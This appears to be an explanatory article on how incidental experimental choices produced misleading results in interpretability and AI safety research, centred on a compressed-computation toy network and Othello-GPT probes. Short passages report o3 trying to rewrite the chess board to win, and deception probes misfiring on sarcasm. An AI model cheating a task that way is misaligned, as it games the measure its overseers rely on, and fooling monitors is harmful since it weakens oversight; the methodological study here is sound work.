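# Incidental design choices behind headline results in interpretability and AI safety research

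## What an incidental design choice is and how it can produce a finding

Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled 97.6 percent of 500 prime numbers as prime in March 2023 but only 2.4 percent in June. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) also tested 500 composite numbers in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They found that the March version called nearly every number prime and the June version called nearly every number composite, so neither could really tell primes from composites.

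An *incidental choice* is a setting of an experiment that the hypothesis does not mention and that the researchers could have set differently. For example, a test of whether GPT-4 had got worse at mathematics used a list made up only of primes, which the question did not require. Interpretability and AI safety research involves many such settings, including the labels in the training data, the scale of a network's outputs, the layout of a prompt and the program that grades the answers. Most of them do no harm, but a few have produced a headline result more or less by themselves.

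The choice does harm when it creates a *confound*, a factor that varies together with the factor under study and could produce the same result. On a list of only primes, a model that is good at arithmetic gets the same score as one that always answers "prime". Researchers can look for confounds with an *ablation*, which repeats an experiment with one component removed or replaced to see whether the result depends on it. Swapping the primes for composites was an ablation. They can also work out a *null baseline*, the score a method gets where the claimed structure cannot exist. A program that always prints "prime" would have scored 100 percent on the original list, so a high score on that list was not evidence of arithmetic skill. A *factorial design* tests every combination of two or more factors so that a reader can separate their effects. Here that means testing two versions of the model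 on both primes and composites, which gives four scores instead of two.

### When the choice is to blame

Saying that a design choice drove a finding means predicting the results of two experiments. The finding should disappear if researchers change the choice and hold the hypothesised cause fixed, and it should remain if they remove the hypothesised cause and keep the choice.

If a finding disappears when researchers change a design choice, that does not prove the choice produced it, because the change may have broken something else. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain song region in the brain, the bird stops singing, yet birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits downstream. Similarly,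 a new prompt format could make an effect disappear only because the language model no longer parses the question.

Removing the cause is not enough either. If the finding stays, the choice is sufficient to produce it, but the cause might be sufficient too. When both are, the finding is overdetermined. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) think overdetermination is common in neural networks, where redundant pathways can each produce the same behaviour. A critic who has run only one of the two experiments still has a real argument, but it is weaker than it would be with both.

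Once the incidental choice is accounted for, a finding may disappear, survive with a different explanation, or survive in a weaker or narrower form. GPT-4's score on primes, for example, collapsed because its default guess changed, not because it lost an ability. Emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning (further training) on narrowly harmful data, illustrates the weaker form. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd data, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, and a grader still judged 5.88 percent of its coherent answers misaligned. A study that measures a higher rate after harmful training still has a finding, but the effect is probably smaller than reported.

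Narayanan and Kapoor's findings cast doubt on the claim that GPT-4 got worse at mathematics, but not on the narrower claim that its answers to this list changed.

### Claims about the inside of a model

Interpretability claims are about what happens inside a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes descriptive claims that a model contains some piece of information from causal claims that intervening on some internal part changes what the model does.

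Suppose a network classifies film reviews as positive or negative. As it processes a review, it computes internal numbers called *activations*. This network has only two, and for one favourable review they are (2, 1). It then uses the activations to compute *logits*, one raw score for each possible answer. In this simple example, the first activation serves as the logit for "positive" and the second as the logit for "negative", so the logits are 2 and 1. The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by their sum. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ is about 2.72, the network gives "positive" a probability of 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73.

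A *loss function* measures how wrong the network is. A common one is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label, here −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce that number over many examples.

A hostile review might produce activations (1, 3). A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains separately to predict some property of the input from the activations. A probe for favourable opinion might learn to subtract the second activation from the first and answer "favourable" if the result is above zero. That gives 2 − 1 = 1 for the favourable review and 1 − 3 = −2 for the hostile one. The probe's weights, (1, −1), form a vector, and the researcher may take this *direction* in activation space to represent favourable opinion. That claim is descriptive. To test the causal claim that the direction affects the network's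 output, she can add twice the direction to the hostile review's activations: (1, 3) + 2 × (1, −1) = (3, 1). The network now classifies the hostile review as positive, with a probability of 0.88.

Incidental choices can affect results even in this toy example. Multiplying both logits by ten leaves every answer the same, but it raises the probability for the favourable review from 0.73 to 0.99995 and reduces the loss almost to zero, which greatly changes any measure of confidence. Similarly, if every favourable review in the probe's training data ends in an exclamation mark, the direction may represent punctuation rather than sentiment. Adding the direction to the activations would not show which one it represents, because the answer would flip just as readily if the network had learned to rely on exclamation marks.

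Something similar happens with real probes. Gupta and colleagues ran two published deception probes on honest text that resembles deception: sarcasm, answers to a "wrong answers only" game, and an actor rehearsing a liar's line. The probes often flagged this text as deceptive. Gupta and colleagues cite 2024 work by Arditi and colleagues as an example of better practice. That work found a direction behind refusals of harmful requests in several models, and the refusals stopped when it was removed. It also checked that the models' general abilities stayed close to where they had been.

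### Claims about behaviour

A behavioural safety claim describes what a model does, without examining its internals. Gupta and colleagues give the general form of such a claim as "in setting S, according to evaluator E, behaviour B occurs at rate p". The incidental choices are in S and E, which are easy to forget when repeating B and p.

E alone can matter a lot. The evaluator is often another language model that scores each answer, and scores past a threshold count as misaligned. When Gupta and colleagues re-scored one fixed set of answers, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent, depending on which judge they used and whether a score exactly at the threshold counted.

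Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, describe similar problems in research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers do not want. They distinguish capability, whether a model can do something, from propensity, whether it tends to. In one experiment, language models played chess against a strong chess program, and the experimenters counted how often the models cheated. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as good evidence. But the definition of a "hack" also included merely unexpected moves, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, so a bad move would also count as a hack.

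The paper's title refers to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, which went wrong partly because the trainers unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. The psychologist Herb Terrace noticed this only when he reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee and counted how often it happened. In a language-model experiment, the prompt can likewise cue the behavior researchers hope to see without their realizing it.

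### Fraud, bugs and noise

Incidental choices are mostly visible in the methods section or the released code, which is how critics find them, and making them is not fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor thanked the researchers behind the prime-number study for making their experiments so easy to reproduce.

Collecting more data reduces sampling noise but not the effect of an incidental design choice. A list of 50,000 primes would presumably have shown the same collapse as the list of 500, with tighter error bars. For the same reason, a replication that copies every setting will tend to reproduce the mistake along with the finding.

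Coding errors are harder to distinguish from incidental choices. A coding error makes a program do something its authors did not intend, whereas an incidental choice is a setting they chose or left at its default, and might well defend. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-examined a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to earn good ratings. The paper had reported that this training made models more convincing but not more often correct. The critics found that in its main question-answering task, the code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model, which did the rating, was not given the stories. The critics call these bugs, but the original authors told them that limited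 information was part of the design, because human evaluators also work with limited information.

The critics then re-ran one setting with the full stories, a newer model and a few other changes, and training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. Their conclusion that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original effect in that setting seems too strong. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising ratings and falling accuracy did not return. The other changes must have contributed to the original effect's disappearance, but the critics did not have the computing budget to find out which ones did.

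### The dead salmon

Interpretability researchers have borrowed an analogy for false findings from brain imaging. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. fMRI analysis divides the scan into small volumes called voxels and tests each for a change in signal. In their full article, Bennett and colleagues report an 81 cubic millimetre cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

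A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels. At a threshold that gives one false positive per thousand tests, around 130 of them should appear active by chance, and some will form clusters because neighbouring voxels carry similar signals. After the experimenters corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds.

The salmon's brain activity was noise, and a standard correction removed it. Similar false findings in interpretability are harder to remove. Méloux and colleagues use "dead salmon" for any case in which researchers run a full analysis on a system that they know contains no relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. They gave BERT, an early language model, random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a probe on the activations. The probe could still tell positive from negative sentences with some accuracy. Different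 words produce different activations even in a random network, so a probe can find traces of sentiment in a network that has learned nothing. A probe's accuracy on a trained network therefore means little without comparison to its accuracy on a random one. Other researchers have found the same problem with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

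Méloux and colleagues think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations often fit the same evidence equally well. The dataset, metric or random seed then determines which one a researcher finds. Hu and colleagues mention activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Its results can vary with how the researcher corrupts the input and which metric she uses. Comparing with a random network does little to solve this problem, because the explanation she found and the ones she missed may all fit the trained network well.

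### An older complaint

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, argued that machine learning papers often fail to identify the sources of empirical gains. Researchers propose several changes, report a better score and never test which change improved it. Lipton and Steinhardt's main example was a re-examination by Melis and colleagues of new network designs for language modelling. The published gains had come from better tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that researchers fix before training. With equal tuning, the LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997, scored best. Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that researchers were catering to reviewers' taste for novelty. They also noted that an ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and is sometimes impractical to run.

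When a language model's improvement comes from tuning rather than the proposed method, the damage is mostly misplaced credit, because the model still scores better. The same mistake can do more damage in interpretability and safety research, where the explanation is usually the point. For example, a deception detector is not much use if it actually detects sarcasm.

Eight years later, Gupta and colleagues still find that studies of deception, scheming and similar behaviour routinely report a single configuration. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of behaviours that could lead to a loss of human control. Three raters judged whether each test measured what it was meant to, covered the full scope of the behaviour, and carried over to real use. No study rated high on the last criterion.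 A poor rating marks a risk but does not refute a study's findings. The ratings also depend on choices such as how strictly to score. For situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances), strict scoring of the same studies gives a verdict of "highly implausible", while generous scoring could give "weakly plausible".

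## A small network that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons

A network can represent features of its input, such as the presence of a dog in a photograph, as directions in activation space. A 50-dimensional space can hold at most 50 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. In *superposition*, a network uses such nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in toy models, which are very small networks trained on artificial tasks so that researchers can hope to work out everything they do.

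Because the directions are not quite perpendicular, one active feature looks like slight activity in several others. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because two are seldom active at once. One of the toy models had five features to represent in two dimensions. It represented only the two most important when the features were always active, but represented more of them, with some interference, when they were sparse.

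Computing with features in superposition is harder than storing them. In *computation in superposition*, a layer computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons by sharing neurons among functions. Elhage and colleagues found a small case in which a network computed absolute values this way. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit prove a lower bound on the number of neurons needed that grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of functions, which leaves room for networks that compute far more functions than they have neurons. But even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them. Researchers who want to test interpretability methods on computation in superposition therefore need a trained network that does it.

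### The network and its loss

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) tested a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. They needed test networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and one of these networks seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons.

The network takes 100 inputs. Each is zero 99 percent of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. For each input x, the network has to output x + ReLU(x), where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. It has 50 neurons, each of which computes the ReLU of one weighted sum.

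The network first embeds its inputs in a space of 1,000 dimensions, giving each input its own random direction of length 1. This embedding stays fixed during training. The neurons read from that space and write their results back into it. A *residual connection* carries the embedded inputs around the neurons and adds them to the neurons' results. To get output number 7, the network measures how far the total points along direction number 7. Since the residual connection already supplies the x in x + ReLU(x), the neurons apparently have only the 100 ReLUs left to compute.

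The naive solution with 50 neurons is to give one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignore the other 50. When an ignored input x is active, the network outputs 0 instead of ReLU(x), so the squared error is ReLU(x)². Half the time x is negative and the error is zero. The other half, x is uniform between 0 and 1, and x² averages 1/3. The average squared error for an ignored input is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, or about 0.1667. The 50 inputs with their own neurons have no error, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.0833.

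The trained network reached a loss of about 0.06. It treated all 100 inputs much alike, with several neurons contributing to each. It appeared to be computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

Braun and colleagues were fairly careful about this. They suspected that their network depended less on sparse inputs than a network doing computation in superposition should, but they could not settle the question, and they used a separate name, "compressed computation". *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), the short summary on the website of their organisation, Apollo Research, left out that doubt and described a toy model that implements more computations than it has neurons.

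### An extra term in the labels

The residual connection caused the problem. It was supposed to pass each x through unchanged, but it didn't, because the embedding directions were random and so not exactly perpendicular.

Suppose there are only two inputs, 1 and 0, with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The embedded input is (1, 0). Reading it along the first direction correctly gives 1, but reading it along the second gives 0.6 instead of 0. The correct outputs are 2 and 0, so the neurons have to add 1 to the first output, which is the ReLU they were meant to compute, and −0.6 to the second, which is not part of computing any ReLU.

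For the general case, let W_E be the matrix whose rows are the 100 directions, W_Eᵀ its transpose, I the identity matrix and f(x) the neurons' contribution.

1. The residual connection embeds the inputs x and reads them back, which gives W_E W_Eᵀ x. The full output is W_E W_Eᵀ x + f(x).
2. The error is the target minus the output: x + ReLU(x) − W_E W_Eᵀ x − f(x).
3. Writing M for I − W_E W_Eᵀ turns this into ReLU(x) + Mx − f(x).

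This is exactly the error of a plain layer of neurons, with no residual connection, trained on the labels ReLU(x) + Mx. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) derived this equivalence in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. M, which nobody had put into the task on purpose, mixes every input into the labels of the others, so they called it the *mixing matrix*.

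In 1,000 dimensions two random directions overlap much less than in the example, typically by about 0.03. But each input leaks into 99 outputs, and the leaks add up. A network that computed 50 of the ReLUs exactly and ignored the mixing would score about 0.116 on these labels. Bhagat and colleagues point out that the figure of 0.0833 holds only for labels without mixing. The mixing therefore worsens the naive solution's score, yet the trained network did better than 0.0833.

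### Removing the mixing

Bhagat and colleagues trained the plain version of the network, which let them choose any M. The network reproduced the original results when M came from a random embedding. A matrix of random numbers gave the same general pattern, and a random symmetric matrix matched the original results almost exactly. The embedding therefore seems to have mattered only because of the mixing it caused.

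With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs, even though computation in superposition should not need any mixing. As the standard deviation of M's entries increased from 0 to 0.08, the loss fell steadily at first, reached its lowest point near 0.03 and then rose.

These results did not rule out one defence. The original team had considered the residual stream (the running total that the residual connection carries) and judged that the network needed it because of training dynamics, not as the source of the low loss. This was reasonable, because noise sometimes helps training find a solution that is also good without the noise. In that case, a network trained on clean labels might fail only because training got stuck.

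To test this, Bhagat and colleagues took a network that had learned the low-loss solution from mixed labels and continued training it on clean ones. If mixing had only helped the network find a good solution, the network should have kept its advantage, at least for a while. Instead, its loss immediately returned to the naive level.

The weights supported the same conclusion. A matrix stretches some directions more than others. Its singular vectors give those directions, and its singular values give the amount of stretching. Each neuron mostly read from and wrote to the space spanned by the top 50 singular vectors of I + M. The layer preserved roughly those 50 directions and strongly weakened the other 50, with a sharp drop in between.

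Linear algebra helps explain these findings. The most common inputs, apart from all zeros, have only one active entry. Because the network has no biases, doubling a positive input doubles the response, so one response per input describes everything the network does with inputs of this kind. Side by side, the 100 responses form a 100 × 100 matrix, which should equal the identity on clean labels. But every response is a combination of the same 50 output patterns, one per neuron, so the matrix has rank 50 at most. By the Eckart–Young theorem, such a matrix differs from the identity by a total squared error of at least 50, and the naive solution's error is exactly 50. No choice of weights can therefore bring the loss below 0.0833 with one active input and clean labels.

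Mixing changes the target matrix for positive inputs from I to I + M. The identity stretches all directions equally, so it does not matter which 50 the network leaves out. I + M stretches some directions more than others, so a network can get a smaller error by covering the 50 it stretches most and leaving out the 50 it stretches least. This is probably much of the reason the mixed labels were easier, and it is consistent with the directions that the neurons had learned. This explanation is incomplete because negative inputs have a different target and the ReLU restricts what the layer can do with them.

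Bhagat and colleagues also built a network by hand from M alone, by factoring the matrix into two smaller ones, the first with no negative entries. Without any training on the ReLU task, its loss was below 0.0833 for a range of mixing sizes. This comes close to the second of the two experiments needed to blame a design choice, which keeps the choice but removes the supposed cause. However, the hand-built network still shares neurons, and its loss was higher than the trained network's.

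The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the critique's curves come from single runs, without error bars. This is a fair objection to the exact shape of the curve for different mixing sizes, but it matters less for the result on clean labels, because with a floor of 0.0833 a very sparse network could gain almost nothing by luck.

### Two checks that missed it

Braun and colleagues had checked for interference from the embedding by switching on one input and testing whether the noise in the other outputs came from the residual path or from the neurons. Most of it came from the neurons. But this test only compares the sizes of the two contributions in a trained network. It doesn't show what the neurons were responding to, and some of their "noise" may have been a correction for the residual path's errors.

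The team chose an embedding width of 1,000 dimensions because the trained network beat the naive baseline there, while smaller embeddings caused more interference and worse performance. The width also determines the amount of mixing. At 1,000 dimensions the typical entry of M is about 0.03, almost exactly where the later experiments found the greatest benefit. At 100 dimensions it would be about 0.1, beyond the range those experiments covered and well past the point where the loss had begun to rise. Choosing a width at which the network beat the baseline would thus tend to select a helpful amount of mixing, even though nobody was looking for it.

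A separate choice hid the network's dependence on sparsity. The team trained networks at several levels of sparsity but tested each one only at its own training level, where it did well. Bhagat and colleagues tested each network at all levels and found two different solutions. Networks trained with inputs active up to about 5 percent of the time spread each input over several neurons. They did well on sparse inputs and less well on dense ones. Networks trained with inputs active at least 20 percent of the time assigned one neuron each to about half the inputs and handled the rest with a constant offset that approximated their average value. On dense inputs, this beats the naive solution without any superposition. The original tests covered the first kind of network only at the sparse end of the range and the second kind only at the dense end, so the results looked like one solution that worked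 at every level.

The mistake also affected the evaluation of the method that the toy model was meant to test. Braun and colleagues reported that the method had found 100 components, each computing x + ReLU(x) for one input, and counted this as recovering the known mechanisms. The components did use much the same neurons as the network did for each input. But the list of known mechanisms left out the mixing, so matching it was weaker evidence for the method than it seemed.

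### Raising the exponent

Removing the residual connection makes the labels clean, but a network trained that way with squared error learns the naive solution instead of computing in superposition. Lucius Bushnaq, one of the original team, responded to the critique by suggesting that a loss that punishes large errors more heavily might work better. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tried this in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Stefan Heimersheim had also worked on both the original paper and the one that refuted it.

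They removed the residual connection and trained 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLUs, using the average fourth power of the error instead of the average square. The network now handled all 100 inputs about equally well. They measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the error across inputs by its mean. This ratio is 1 if half the inputs have no error and the other half all have the same nonzero error. With squared error it was 0.999. With exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 it was between 0.028 and 0.046, and it hardly varied over ten random seeds. So the choice of 4 in particular didn't matter, since every exponent they tested above 2 gave similarly even results.

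The reason is that sharing neurons does not reduce the squared error. Suppose one input is active with value 1. Under the naive solution, the squared error is 0 if the input has a neuron and 1 if it does not, which averages 1/2. If the network instead shares its neurons as evenly as possible, the active input produces 1/2 at its own output, for a squared error of 1/4. It also leaks into the other 99 outputs, and the squares of those leaks add up to another 1/4, so the total is again 1/2.

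Linda and Phil worked through the mathematics after Linda had run into the same problem in toy models of superposition. They found that in the smallest case, three features in two dimensions, arranging the features as an equilateral triangle gives exactly the same squared error as representing two and dropping the third. They also trained tiny networks with several losses. Those trained on squared error showed no consistent arrangement, whereas those trained on the fourth power of the error showed a clear pattern when one feature was active at a time. They concluded that squared error neither favours nor discourages superposition, so anything else in the experiment can determine whether superposition occurs.

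In the ReLU task, the case of two active inputs with opposite signs probably determines whether sharing neurons helps. If the two inputs share a neuron, the negative one can cancel the positive one before the ReLU, and the neuron gives the wrong answer. A neuron that serves a single input never has this problem. Sharing is no better than the naive solution when one input is active and often worse when two are.

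Fourth powers favor the shared solution instead. The naive solution's average loss is still 1/2, since 1 to any power is 1. Under even sharing, the error of 1/2 at the active output now adds only 1/16 to the loss. The leaks add almost nothing if they are spread over 99 outputs, because the fourth power of a small number is tiny. The shared solution's loss is therefore about an eighth of the naive one's, and the network can reduce it further by raising the response above 1/2 and accepting more leakage. The trained network's outputs were about 0.81 of the correct value.

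Superposition can still appear in networks trained on squared error. Elhage and colleagues found it in networks trained on squared error weighted by the importance of each feature. But those networks applied a ReLU to their outputs, which removed negative interference so that it added nothing to the loss. When they trained networks without the ReLU, superposition did not appear. The compressed-computation network has no ReLU after its outputs.

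### Evidence that the new network shares its neurons

The first network had beaten its baseline for the wrong reason, so a low loss alone would not be very convincing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore worked out how the new network operates. Each input strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, which they call its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights then identify the input from which neurons fired.

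They tested this by placing the activations from one input on the codeword neurons of another. If the codeword identifies the input, the strongest output should now belong to the second input, and it did for every pair they could test (those with codewords of equal length). They also replaced the trained weights with a formula that, given the codewords, has only three adjustable numbers. The resulting network's loss was 1.13 times the trained network's, compared with about 28 times for the naive solution and about 56 times for a random network.

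They also found that putting the random embedding back, without the residual connection, did not change the solution. Their experiments and the earlier ones cover three of the four combinations of residual connection and exponent. They do not report results for the fourth power with the residual connection in place, which a crossed design would have included.

A separate group, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trained the same kind of network at widths from 50 to 400 neurons, with twice as many features as neurons. They measured how much the features interfere under the best linear readout of the neurons. Interference was within 0.1% of the theoretical minimum at every width when the networks were trained on fourth-power error, but 18 to 33 times the minimum when they were trained on squared error.

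This supports the claim that the loss decides the outcome, but a score near 1 is little evidence of what a network has learned. The null baseline, an untrained random arrangement of 100 features over 50 neurons, scored 1.02. Borobia and colleagues also calculated how many features can be active at once before a linear rule with a threshold must fail for at least one of them. At a width of 50, the limit was about 4.5 for the trained networks and 3.2 for random arrangements. The trained networks had a higher limit at every width, but their advantage shrank from 42 percent at 50 neurons to 18 percent at 400. Training finds better arrangements than chance does, though perhaps only slightly better ones in larger networks.

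### What remains unexplained

The original network's advantage depends on the mixing matrix M, but nobody has fully explained how its 50 neurons use M. Bhagat and colleagues built a network from M that has a similar pattern of losses, but its loss is higher and its weights are less sparse than the trained network's.

In the repaired network, which is better understood, some neurons in a codeword respond more strongly than others, and making their responses equal raises the loss. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to respond less strongly, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found about as much variation in a hand-designed code in which every neuron belonged to the same number of codewords, so differences in that number cannot be the whole explanation. The particular codewords learned in training may not matter much, since the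 best hand-designed set did slightly better in the three-number formula.

It is also unclear how far the result extends. A version with 1,000 features and 500 neurons still spread its error evenly, but it was not checked for codewords. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that the network has a single layer and underestimates its outputs, and that its low loss does not establish the kind of accuracy that theoretical constructions guarantee for logical operations. In a deeper network, the errors of one layer would feed into the next, and some of those constructions need extra layers to correct them. It is not known whether training would also find such corrections.

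## How board squares were labelled in the Othello-playing model

An unnoticed term got into the labels used to train the compressed-computation network. Labels can also mislead researchers who use them only to train probes on a finished network. In the best-known example, relabelling the squares in the board game Othello reversed a conclusion about how a network represents the board.

Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs flip to the player's colour, so one move can change squares some distance away.

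In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3, D3, and nothing in the data described a board or the rules. Given the start of a new game, the trained network, Othello-GPT, proposed an illegal next move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. Memorisation could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible first moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained again.

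### Why the board looked non-linear

Li and colleagues suspected that the network represented the state of the board internally. For each square, they trained probes to classify it as "black", "white" or "empty" from the network's 512 activations at a given layer. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and outputs the label with the largest sum. A non-linear probe has a layer of ReLU neurons between the activations and the output, so it can do some of the computation itself.

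At the best layer, the linear probes were wrong 20.4 percent of the time and the non-linear ones 1.7 percent. On a network with random weights, the lowest error rates were 26.7 and 25.4 percent. Training the network therefore greatly reduced the non-linear probes' error but only slightly reduced the linear probes' error. The high error on the random network also showed that the non-linear probe was not simply working out the whole board from traces of the move list.

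Interventions also favoured the non-linear probe. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until this probe classified one square as a different colour, then checked whether the network's predictions were legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.22 errors per case, compared with 2.23 without any adjustment. Adjustments based on the linear probes produced more errors than making no adjustment. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

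This mattered beyond Othello because much interpretability research assumes that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Othello-GPT looked like a fairly convincing counterexample.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained network but changed the probes' labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" when black is to move and "yours" when white is.

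Linear probes reached at most 75.0 percent accuracy with the old labels, but 99.6 percent with the new ones. That is slightly higher than the 98.7 percent that non-linear probes reached with the old labels.

Interventions also became simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors per case, compared with 0.12 for the earlier non-linear method and 2.72 with no intervention.

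The idea came from a neuron Neel Nanda had noticed, which responded to a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2 at odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours at even-numbered moves. He trained separate linear probes on odd and even moves, keeping the colour labels, and both were nearly perfect. The colour labels were therefore a problem only because one probe had to handle both players' turns.

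### Colour as a product

Let m be +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then c = m × t:

| Whose disc | To move | m | t | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Mine | White | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| Yours | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| Yours | White | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

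If the four cases are equally common, the average of c × m is zero, because c × m = m²t = t and t averages zero. By the same reasoning, the average of c × t is zero. Colour is therefore uncorrelated with either m or t alone, even though the two together determine it completely.

A linear probe given only m and t computes a score am + bt + k and outputs "black" if the score is positive. Getting both black cases right requires a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0, which add up to give k > 0. Getting both white cases right requires a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0, which give k < 0, so no choice of weights gets all four cases right. This function is called exclusive or, or XOR.

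Some weights get three of the four cases right, but ordinary training does not produce them, because with balanced cases the usual loss is lowest when a, b and k are all zero. The probe then gives each colour a probability of one half.

A non-linear probe, by contrast, can compute m × t, because m × t = |m + t| − 1 and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Li and colleagues' non-linear probes could therefore have found two linear features and multiplied them.

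This explanation also roughly predicts the linear probes' accuracy. About 47 percent of squares are empty, averaged over a game. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score 47 + 53/2, or 73.5 percent. Nanda and colleagues' probes got 75.0 percent, and Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, got at most 75.8 percent on a network they trained themselves. Guessing alone does not account for Li and colleagues' higher score of 79.6 percent.

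Part of the excess may come from a small imbalance between "mine" and "yours". *othello gpt 0* (2025), a replication on a 6 × 6 board, points out that the disc just played and the discs it captured always belong to the player who is not about to move. "Yours" is therefore a little more common than "mine", which makes t a weak clue to colour.

The algebra rules out reading colour from m and t, but a network could still compute their product and give it a direction of its own. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of toy models, cites an observation by Marks that XOR directions are common in models. The low scores suggest that Othello-GPT has no such direction, or at most a weak one. The direction would be of little use for finding legal moves, since swapping all the colours along with the player to move leaves those moves unchanged.

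Blaming a design choice for a result requires two experiments. Relabelling the squares was one of them. It changed the labels but kept the same network, and linear probes then succeeded. The algebra can replace the other experiment, because it predicts that linear probes will fail with the old labels even if the network represents m and t perfectly linearly.

### What survived

The claim that Othello-GPT tracks the board became stronger, because a much simpler method could now find and edit the network's representation of the board. The claim that this representation is non-linear was reversed. Nanda and colleagues write that their results add to the first paper and do not contradict it. This is true of the first paper's measurements, since linear probes still cannot read black and white from the network. But the results do contradict its conclusion, because non-linear probes were needed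 only when squares were labelled black and white.

An analogy from Wattenberg makes the reversal look less clear-cut. Suppose a network that calculates gravitational forces has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. For Othello-GPT, findings about how the network works support the labels "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads, which collect information from earlier moves, use only one player's moves, and Hazineh and colleagues found the same in their own network.

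*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises an older worry about the first study, that the probe, rather than the network, might have computed the board. The relabelling shows fairly precisely what each one computed. The network did the hard part, tracking the flips, and the non-linear probe only had to do a multiplication.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by calculating how well a predictor can do without simulating any flips. It knows who placed each disc and how long ago, but treats the disc as if it had never changed colour. From these simple cues, which are comparable to prompt format in tests of evaluation awareness, the predictor reached 80 percent accuracy on colour and 81 percent on "mine" and "yours". Garg also trained both kinds of probe with both sets of labels, which makes a complete factorial design:

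| Labels | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 74.5% | 89.2% |
| Mine, yours, empty | 98.6% | 98.5% |

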